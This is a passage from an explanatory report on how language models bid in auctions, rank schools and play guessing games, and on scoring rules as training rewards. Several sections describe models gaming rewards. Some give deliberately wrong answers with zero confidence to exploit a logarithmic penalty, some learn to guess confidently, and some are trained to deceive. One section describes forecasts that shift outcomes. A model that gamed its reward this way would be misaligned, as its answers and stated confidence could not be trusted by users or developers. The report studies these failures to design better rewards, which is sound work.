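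The order of difficulty across auctions matches the human order better. The five auctions with private values form ten pairs, and in eight of them GPT-4o made the larger error in the same auction as people did. The same was true of five pairs out of six for Claude and Gemini, which had enough data on only four of the auctions. Llama-3-8B reversed the human order in all three pairs that the researchers could check, and GPT-5-mini's errors with private values were too small to rank meaningfully. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that designers use several non-reasoning models to predict which of two auctions people will handle worse, but not how large the errors will be.

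A fixed bidding habit could produce the most important part of this agreement, the human ordering of first-price and second-price auctions, even if neither auction was harder for the model. Suppose a bidder ignores the payment rule and always bids 85 percent of its value. With three bidders, it would score 27.5 in a first-price auction, where the recommended bid is two-thirds of the value, and 15 in a second-price auction, where the recommended bid is the whole value. GPT-4o scored 27.6 in the first-price auction. In the second-price auction, it scored 8.7 in the main run and between 11.8 and 14.8 in other runs.

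### How reliable are the human figures?

The published experiments rarely include individual bids, so Shah and colleagues reconstructed them. They fitted a mixture of people who bid close to the theory, above it and below it to the statistics each paper reported, such as the share of bids above value. They then simulated bids from the mixture and scored them. Varying the mixture 2,000 times within what the statistics allow gave a range for each of the five private-value figures, such as 4.5 to 6.8 for the basic second-price auction. The ranges reflect gaps in the published statistics, not differences between people. The two common-value figures have no range. The researchers use the figures only to judge order and direction.

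Even so, the figure for human error in first-price auctions looks too high. It comes from Kagel and Levin's five-bidder auctions and is based, according to the appendix, on bids "essentially at value". With five bidders, the theoretical bid is 80 percent of value, so bidding the full value is 25 percent too high, almost exactly the 24.8 in the table. But about 90 percent of the bids in Kagel and Levin's first-price auctions were below value. Unless nearly all of these were only slightly below, the true human error was smaller, and the range of 22.3 to 27.3 doesn't account for this.

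The common-value scores are harder to interpret. The true value was between $20 and $29, and each bidder's estimate could be wrong by up to $20. The first-price equilibrium formula in the appendix holds only for estimates at least $20 from both ends of the range of true values. No estimate could meet that condition here, because it would have to be at least $40 and at most $9. If the researchers applied that formula to the models' bids, even a perfect bidder could have scored badly. So GPT-5-mini's scores of 30 and 15 suggest that it had more trouble with common values than with private ones, but they don't show how much more.

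Profits are clearer evidence of the winner's curse, though the paper reports them only for GPT-4o. In first-price auctions, winning GPT-4o bidders lost $2.54 on average with four bidders and $5.55 with seven, where no winner made a profit. Under second-price rules, they gained $1.30 with four bidders and lost $2.83 with seven. People also lost more when they had more rivals.

Experience didn't help GPT-4o in a separate test of 15 rounds. The model could read a record of its own values and profits and everyone's past bids, which is all a no-regret learner would need to work out what other bids would have earned. Its first-price score was 25.2 in both the first and the last five rounds, and its second-price score rose from 12.8 to 14.5, which could be chance. GPT-4o only read the record and wasn't trained on it, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained it on those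 profits.

### Clocks, payoff trees and advice about rejection

If language models have trouble comparing cases, the changes that help people should help them too. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google. They started with the second-price auction and a clock version that hid rivals' exits. The table shows the average difference between bid and value:

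| Model | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The clock auction brought every model closer to truthful bidding, even without telling them when rivals dropped out, information that had helped people. Overbids and underbids cancel out in these averages, so they understate some of the errors. Claude's sealed bids missed its value by about $2 on average, whether above or below.

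People also bid better when they submit a sealed bid and then just watch a clock. Shah and colleagues tried something similar by describing the sealed bid as an automatic exit price on a simulated clock. GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8 to 6.2 and Claude's from 8.1 to 7.1, but Gemini's rose from 5.0 to 9.3. They point out that Gemini was already bidding close to truthfully, which could explain why it didn't improve, but not why its error nearly doubled.

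Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed bid and added text to the instructions. Their "payoff tree" explains that a bidder either wins and pays the second-highest bid or loses and pays nothing. It adds that the bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not how much a winner pays. A shorter "safety" text makes only this last point. They tested similar texts in deferred acceptance, with four students and four schools. The safety text there begins "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate", and explains that a student's ranking determines only the order in which schools consider the student.

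Other prompts asked the models to think harder, either about the other participants or about what would follow a rejection:

| Added text | Average distance between bid and value | Pairs of schools in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.20 | 4.2% |
| Payoff tree | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| Why honesty is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| What will the others do? | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| What do the others think you will do? | $3.87 | 9.1% |
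| What if your first choice rejects you? | – | 7.8% |
| What if your first two choices reject you? | – | 5.1% |

A list of four schools contains six pairs, so an error of 4.2 percent is about one wrong pair in every four lists, and 0.2 percent is about one in every 80 lists. The effect is striking because similar explanations hardly changed how people ranked schools. But the models had an easier task than most applicants. The instructions listed each student's true order of preference, so a model could report it honestly by copying it. A reassuring sentence may have been enough to stop the model from changing that order strategically.

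The auction results are less certain. Both helpful texts reduced errors, and each reduction was statistically significant on its own, but neither was significant at the usual 5 percent level after correcting for the 20 prompts tested. All four models improved with each text, which is some evidence that the texts help, although four is a small sample.

With one exception, the prompts about other participants increased the models' errors, even though truthful reporting is the dominant strategy in both tasks. After reading them, the models speculated more about their rivals and bid further from their values, although in the auctions the effect of asking what others think could be due to chance. Gemma was affected most in the matching task, where that question raised its error rate from 2.6 to 14.3 percent. The exception was a prompt stating that all bidders are rational and know this about each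 other, and asking whether there was a strategy they would all converge on. It reduced errors from $3.16 to $2.13, perhaps because the question hints that such a strategy exists.

### A zero that doesn't mean perfect

Zhu and colleagues also tested an obviously strategy-proof version of deferred acceptance, which exists for certain school priorities. One student at a time says whether a particular school is their favourite among those left, and a student who says yes gets that school immediately. All four models had zero ranking error in this version.

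The software's error measure could miss dishonest answers. If a student got a place after one answer, there was no pair of schools to compare, and the software recorded zero error. When the researchers checked each decision instead, they found 16 mistakes in 194 decisions by Claude, 3 in 210 by Gemma and none by the other two. In 13 of its mistakes, Claude turned down the best school available.

An error rate of 8.2 percent of decisions can't be compared with the 6 percent of school pairs that Claude got wrong when it submitted full lists, so the experiment can't show whether obviousness helps language models in matching. Human experiments that compare ranked lists with step-by-step choices can have the same problem if they count only the errors in a final ranking.

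### First-price plans in a second-price auction

The models wrote a short plan with each bid, and Zhu and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 of these plans from sealed second-price auctions. The most common plan would suit a first-price auction. For example, GPT-4o, with a value of $34 for the item, wrote "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid $33.90.

GPT-4o stated such an intention in 66 percent of its plans under first-price rules, 68 percent under second-price and 60 percent under third-price. Its bids averaged between 82 and 88 percent of its value under all three rules, even though bidding above one's value can be profitable in a third-price auction. Kagel and Levin's students were much better at noticing which rule applied. So the idea that bidders carry over familiar rules, which was meant to explain human errors, fits GPT-4o better than it fits people.

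However, most of the models don't seem to have misread the rules. In the basic version, only Claude called the auction "first-price", and it did so in 19 percent of its plans. The others followed a first-price habit without misnaming the auction, and their plans rarely restated the payment rule correctly.

When a plan named an amount, the model almost always bid that amount. But texts that improved the bids did not improve the reasoning stated in the plans. None of 600 plans repeated the point of the safety text, although errors fell by more than a third. Another prompt asked the models to consider the worst case for each possible bid. The share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2 to 43 percent, but the average error fell only from $3.24 to $3.07.

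An engineer who judged these prompts by the models' explanations would therefore have chosen the wrong one. But the finding depends on a crude measure, a search for key phrases in the plans. A language model that classified a sample of the plans agreed only moderately with the search results, and no person has checked the labels.

### More capable models

Zhu and colleagues chose older models like GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024, because they still made enough mistakes for a prompt to correct. In an appendix, they also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5 in the second-price auction. With the standard instructions, these newer models' bids differed from their values by an average of 3 cents. Between 12 and 55 percent of their plans contained a formal argument that truthful bidding is dominant, compared with at most 1.2 percent for any of the older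 models.

Changing how the auction was described brought back large errors in some models. When the researchers presented it as a menu, which had not made people more truthful, Claude Sonnet 5 went from exact truthfulness to an average error of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from 12 cents to $2.24. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

Claude Sonnet 5 derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, which is to bid two-thirds of one's value with three bidders, in 145 plans, most of them with the menu wording. This is the clearest case of a game form misconception in this report, because the mathematics is right for a first-price auction and the plans name that auction. Cason and Plott, by contrast, had to infer what their students were thinking mostly from the prices the students wrote on a card.

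In other tests from 2026, newer models also mostly bid well. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and found that they bid close to truthfully in second-price auctions. Their cooperation rates varied far more, from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), the winning bid was exactly truthful in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout but in only one of 30 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

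The Llama result is narrow, since Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time. A parsing error also nearly changed the result. In the first run, the software took the first number in each reply as the bid, even when that number only marked a step in the model's reasoning, and this made the model look less truthful. None of these tests covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

### What numbers do models choose in guessing games?

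Bidders can bid truthfully without predicting what their rivals will do, but players in the two-thirds guessing game need to predict their opponents' guesses when there are more than two players. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and varied only the description of the opponents. Each model answered 50 times per description, with no actual opponents.

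In 21 of the models, the guess depended on the opponents. The median guess was 20 against humans and zero against other AI models. A guess of 20 is sensible against people, since the winning number in Nagel's experiment was about 25. Most of the other seven models were older or smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 and Claude 3 Haiku 33, whoever the opponents were. GPT-4.1 nano usually guessed zero even against humans, a guess that would have lost in Nagel's groups.

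Kim treats this adjustment as a sign of self-awareness, partly because the models guessed lowest when the opponents were "AI models like you". But their average guess was less than two points lower against those opponents than against other AI models. The rest of the adjustment requires only that a model expect AI models to reason further than people do, which it could have picked up from its training text. Some people adjust in the same way when they play against language models, and *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that they are disproportionately people who can find the dominant choice in the two-player game.

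Other studies disagree about how models compare with people. In *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), models playing the guessing game guessed about 18, where people in published experiments guessed 37. But the agents in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* took at most one step of reasoning, fewer than people typically take. Their guesses did move towards zero over repeated rounds, unlike GPT-4o's bids in repeated auctions. This is easier in the guessing game, where guesses can fall from round to round without deeper reasoning, as those of Nagel's students did.

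Differences between models may explain much of this disagreement. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. Larger models mostly guessed lower, but the largest answered 44.44 almost every time, the number a player reaches after two steps of the elimination described earlier. A smaller model guessed about 1 when heavily compressed, about 45 with lighter compression and 39 with hardly any. Compression doesn't change the game, so these guesses can't come from a stable prediction of what the other players will do.

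Teo concludes that each model retrieves a fixed depth of reasoning for a familiar type of game instead of working it out. The compression result fits that conclusion but also shows how fragile the retrieved answer can be. Each model's guesses clustered around one or two numbers, while people's were spread across several levels. Many copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a group of people, and making the output more random only spreads guesses around the same number.

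The two-player version of the guessing game tests reasoning without prediction, because guessing zero is the dominant strategy whatever the opponent does. Alekseenko and colleagues found that the models still failed to play it, even though they guess lower than people do in large groups. They may be applying a routine from the well-known version with many players, just as GPT-4o seems to apply a familiar routine when it bids below its value in a second-price auction. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

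### Imitation, difficulty or training?

Most language models bid too low in second-price auctions, whereas people tend to bid too high, so the models are not simply reproducing human behaviour. Their low bids make more sense if they imitate what people write rather than what people do. Advice never to pay the full price is common in books and online, but the bids of laboratory subjects hardly appear there.

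When Zhu and colleagues told the models to be risk-averse, the average error rose from $3.20 to $4.71, and nearly every plan mentioned risk. But risk aversion gives bidders no reason to bid below their value in a second-price auction. The models seem to have bid as a cautious person might be expected to, without checking whether caution calls for such bids under these rules.

Imitation can't easily explain why the payoff tree helped, which suggests the models may have real difficulty comparing cases. Another prompt asked them to list their rivals' possible bids and find the best reply to each. This comparison proves that truthful bidding is dominant, but the average error stayed at about $3.25. The models improved when the text laid out the cases for them, but not when it told them to do so themselves. Similarly, Martínez-Marquina and colleagues' subjects did better when both companies actually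 existed and they didn't have to imagine the second. However, the payoff tree also supplied the key fact about payment, which may explain some of the improvement.

GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o differ in age, size and training text as well as in reinforcement learning on reasoning, so comparing them suggests but doesn't establish that this reinforcement learning is the most important influence. Some models without extended reasoning also do well. Llama 4 Scout bid truthfully every time, and GPT-4.1 adjusted its guesses to its opponents, as the reasoning models did. Affonso attributes the newer models' competence to the formal and logical material in their original training text. Claude Sonnet 5's ability to derive an equilibrium made its misreading of the auction more expensive, because it bid a third less than its value, while an older model might have bid only a dollar or two less.

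A better test would use the same model with extended reasoning on and off, in an auction its training text is unlikely to cover. Li's auction with a random surcharge would be a good candidate, since truthful bidding is still dominant there but few people have written about it. A model that had only memorized the standard proof might bid incorrectly, while one that could compare the cases itself would still bid its value.

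## Does a scoring rule work better as a training reward than as a payment?

A scoring rule affects people mainly through their understanding of it, and the students with the urns became less honest when they saw the rule's details. A developer can also use the rule to train a language model, scoring its answers and adjusting the model so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. The model doesn't have to read the rule or work out what it implies.

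### Why rewarding correct answers encourages guessing

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that "I don't know" is never the best response under this grading. Some possible answer must have a chance of being right, so giving it earns more on average than the zero for "I don't know". A random guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

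Most tests that developers use to compare models have the same flaw. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular ones, and nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. In a later experiment, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues had models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). GPT-5 made fewer errors this way, but its accuracy fell from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

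Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't help if the reward ignores it. An answer with a chance *p* of being right gets an average reward of *p* whether the model states 10 percent or 100. Similarly, the losing bidder in the simulated auctions stopped learning because nothing it did changed its payoff. In practice, confidence tends to rise under such a reward. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for correctness alone, and its average confidence rose from about 88 to over 98 percent. They point out that this reward is highest when a model puts all its probability on one correct answer. The model can then become just as certain on questions it gets wrong.

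### Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept the point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence, *q*. The average reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

For any given answer, the model does best by stating *q* = *p*, which earns *p*². Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

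The squared penalty wouldn't work alone. If a model honestly states its probability *p* of being correct, the penalty averages *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero for an answer that is certainly wrong. A model could therefore avoid any penalty by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence, like the student in the earlier example who deliberately failed a quiz question. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

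Another proper scoring rule subtracts −ln *q* if the answer is right and −ln(1 − *q*) if it is wrong. Honest confidence is still best for any given answer, but the average reward is now

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which falls as *p* rises from zero to 1/(1 + *e*), or about 0.27. Below that point, a less likely answer earns more than a likelier one. The table compares average rewards when the stated confidence is honest:

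| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness only | Minus squared error | Minus logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right would get more reward by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate this threshold in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Doubling the squared penalty creates the same problem for chances below 50 percent.

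They then trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on questions about supplied texts, some of which lacked the passages needed to answer. Its accuracy depended heavily on the penalty:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

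With the last two rewards, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on hard questions, where an honest attempt was least likely to succeed. Some responses were "Unknown" with zero confidence.

Models don't always learn to exploit this loophole in training. Damani and colleagues trained a larger model on similar questions, and it reached 59.5 percent accuracy with the logarithmic penalty and 62.1 percent with the squared penalty. But in an artificial prediction task that allowed the model to decline, the logarithmic penalty led it to decline nearly every time.

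### Accuracy and calibration after training

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each depended on two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence level. They also trained another copy of the model on mathematics.

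A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, after grouping answers by stated confidence:

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of task | Calibration error | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
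| Text: none | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Text: correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Text: combined reward | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Maths: none | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| Maths: correctness only | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
| Maths: combined reward | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

The combined reward made the models much better calibrated on the tasks they had trained on, with almost no loss of accuracy. Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks, but the errors there, 21 and 25 points, were still large. The text-trained model also gave conflicting answers to the same question on these tasks, with confidences that added up to more than 100 percent.

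A model can also have a low calibration error by luck. The text model trained only on correctness stated at least 85 percent confidence almost everywhere, so it looked well calibrated on a common-sense test where about 90 percent of its answers happened to be right.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the logarithmic rule in a way that gave the model no incentive to answer badly. The model, Llama 3 8B, first answered a trivia question, and the reward then affected only how it stated its confidence. Its calibration error fell from 35 to 2 points, while its accuracy stayed at 63 percent. Without further training on other kinds of questions, its error fell from 45 to 11 points on medical exam questions but rose from 28 to 29 on common-sense questions.

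Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. On five sets of mathematics problems, the combined reward produced accuracy 4.3 percent lower than their own method, which roughly matched training on correctness alone. This is consistent with the formula, which describes the best final behaviour and not the training steps that lead there. If a model is overconfident and its confidence tends to rise with its accuracy, a step that makes it more accurate can also make it more overconfident, so the two parts of the reward conflict. Ma and colleagues therefore use one reward to adjust the reasoning and answer and another to adjust the stated confidence. Training this way reduced calibration error from 44 points to 13.

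Tan and colleagues found a smaller drop in accuracy, about 1 to 2 points on one set of difficult mathematics problems, when they used the combined reward instead of rewarding correctness alone. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

### What training does differently from payment

Risk aversion gives people a reason to report something other than what they believe under the squared-error rule. Training moves a model towards higher average reward and doesn't penalize variation around that average, so the developer doesn't need the binarized rule's lottery. The model also doesn't have to combine the payoffs from being right and being wrong, as the students had to, because training averages them over thousands of answers.

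This doesn't guarantee that a trained model will never hedge, since it might have learned to from human text. But the experiments suggest that training on the score matters more than telling the model to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told their correctness-trained text model to analyse its doubts, its calibration error fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 9 points even when they told it to skip the analysis.

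A model that only reads about the stakes is more like a student. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models how abstaining would be scored compared with a wrong answer. When the scoring was equivalent to losing one point per error, telling the models this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18, and the other three improved too. So unlike the students, the models did better when they knew the payoffs. But when the penalty was three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero and would have done better by saying "I don't know" every time.

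### Weak and noisy feedback

The squared penalty is as flat near the true probability for a model as it is for a person. If an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right and the model states 80 percent, its average penalty rises by only 0.01. On a single question, stating 80 instead of 70 lowers the penalty by 0.05 if the answer is right and raises it by 0.15 if the answer is wrong, so the overstatement scores better seven times out of ten. The average increase reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 such questions. A training run can include far more than that, so the noise should mostly slow learning, as rare feedback did for the bidding agents.

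But some training methods turn the noise into a bias. GRPO, a popular method, has the model produce a group of responses to each question. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that this division makes forecasts overconfident even under a proper scoring rule.

Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance, and the model's two responses forecast 60 and 80 percent. If the event happens, the higher forecast scores 0.12 more, and if it doesn't, 0.28 less. Over ten such events, of which seven happen, the gains and losses cancel out, as they should, because both forecasts are 10 points off. But dividing by the spread of the two scores makes every gain and loss the same size, so the higher forecast wins seven times and loses three, and training moves the model towards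 80 percent and beyond. The students who drifted towards the extremes after getting feedback may also have counted wins and losses without considering their size. Leaving out the division restores calibration, and both Damani et al. and Tan et al. left it out.

Developers can reduce the noise itself. Ma and colleagues compare the stated confidence both with whether that answer was correct and with the share of correct answers in the whole group. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that a developer who knows the right answer can apply the scoring rule directly to the model's probabilities, which leads to the same optimum without sampling noise. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the developer can observe only the result of the action the model took.

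Proper scoring rules can also lead to different errors in training, even though the same report is best under all of them. Tan and colleagues built some rewards that penalize overstated confidence more than understated confidence, and others that do the opposite. Models trained with the first kind tended to be less confident than models trained with the second. The choice between these rewards wouldn't have mattered if training had reached the optimum.

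### Forecasts that change the outcome

The models that answered badly on purpose could do so because they controlled the event they were forecasting, which was whether their own answer was right. A forecast about the outside world can have the same problem if people act on it.

Suppose depositors read a forecast of whether their bank will fail, and some withdraw their money. The chance of failure is 30 percent plus half of the forecast:

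| Forecast | Chance of failure after the forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Only the forecast of 60 percent is accurate once people have read it. But a forecast of 100 percent has the smallest average penalty, because it makes the outcome more predictable. A forecaster who minimizes that penalty would overstate the risk and make the bank more likely to fail.

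Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when forecasts influence events, the best-scoring report is generally inaccurate. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring report as close as one likes to an accurate one, provided the forecast's influence is limited. No scoring rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes. In a model that includes audits, Chan (2022) found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate a yes-or-no outcome (*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*).

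Most theory of scoring rules assumes that the forecaster has no influence on the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to 1956 and studies conditional forecasts as a way to avoid it.

Training a model only on events that have already happened avoids the problem during training, because the forecasts can't affect those events. The problem could arise if the developer keeps training the model on the results of forecasts that people have acted on. The better the model learned, the worse its forecasts would then be, whereas a person who ignored the payment and said what they believed would do no harm.

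### Training without an answer key

All these rewards require somebody to check the answer. Peer prediction, which scores each report by how well it predicts somebody else's, might replace that check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested this on models that had lost accuracy after being trained to deceive. Training them on peer prediction scores, without using the correct answers, restored most of the lost accuracy. The reports for comparison came from a very small model, with 135 million parameters. Peer prediction with this small model worked better than having a model about 50 times larger judge the answers directly.

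The result is encouraging because peer prediction had made people less truthful in the online experiment described earlier, where players agreed on uninformative reports. A model has less opportunity to coordinate in this way if the model it is compared with doesn't change. But models that learn together might settle on uninformative answers that predict each other well. Peer prediction also can't easily correct a mistake that all the models learned from the same texts, because the shared mistake helps predict the other reports.

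### Raters who exaggerate

Developers also train models on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of responses, and software uses their choices to estimate a reward for training the model. A rater who cares how the model will behave may have a reason to misreport.

Suppose three raters are asked how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their true preferences are 3, 5 and 7. If the developer uses the average and everyone reports honestly, the result is 5. The third rater can raise it to 6 by reporting 10 instead of 7. If the developer uses the median, that report leaves the result at 5. The third rater could change the median only by reporting less than 5, which would move the result further from the 7 they want.

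Real ratings cover many features at once, which makes manipulation harder to prevent. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, the rater gains influence by claiming a strong preference about a feature that no one, including the rater, cares about.

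A fully strategy-proof method can also produce poor results for the group. With *k* raters, its average result in the worst case is at most 1/*k* of the best possible. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. They then estimate each rater's preferences, take the median for each feature and allow for uncertainty in the estimates. Raters can still gain slightly by misreporting, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater compares more pairs.

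These results describe the incentives of raters who correctly work out how their choices affect the model. Actual raters are in much the same position as the subjects in the earlier experiments. They might exaggerate under a median rule because they assume the developer takes an average. Experience wouldn't correct the mistake, because the third rater above would get the same model after reporting 10 as after reporting 7.
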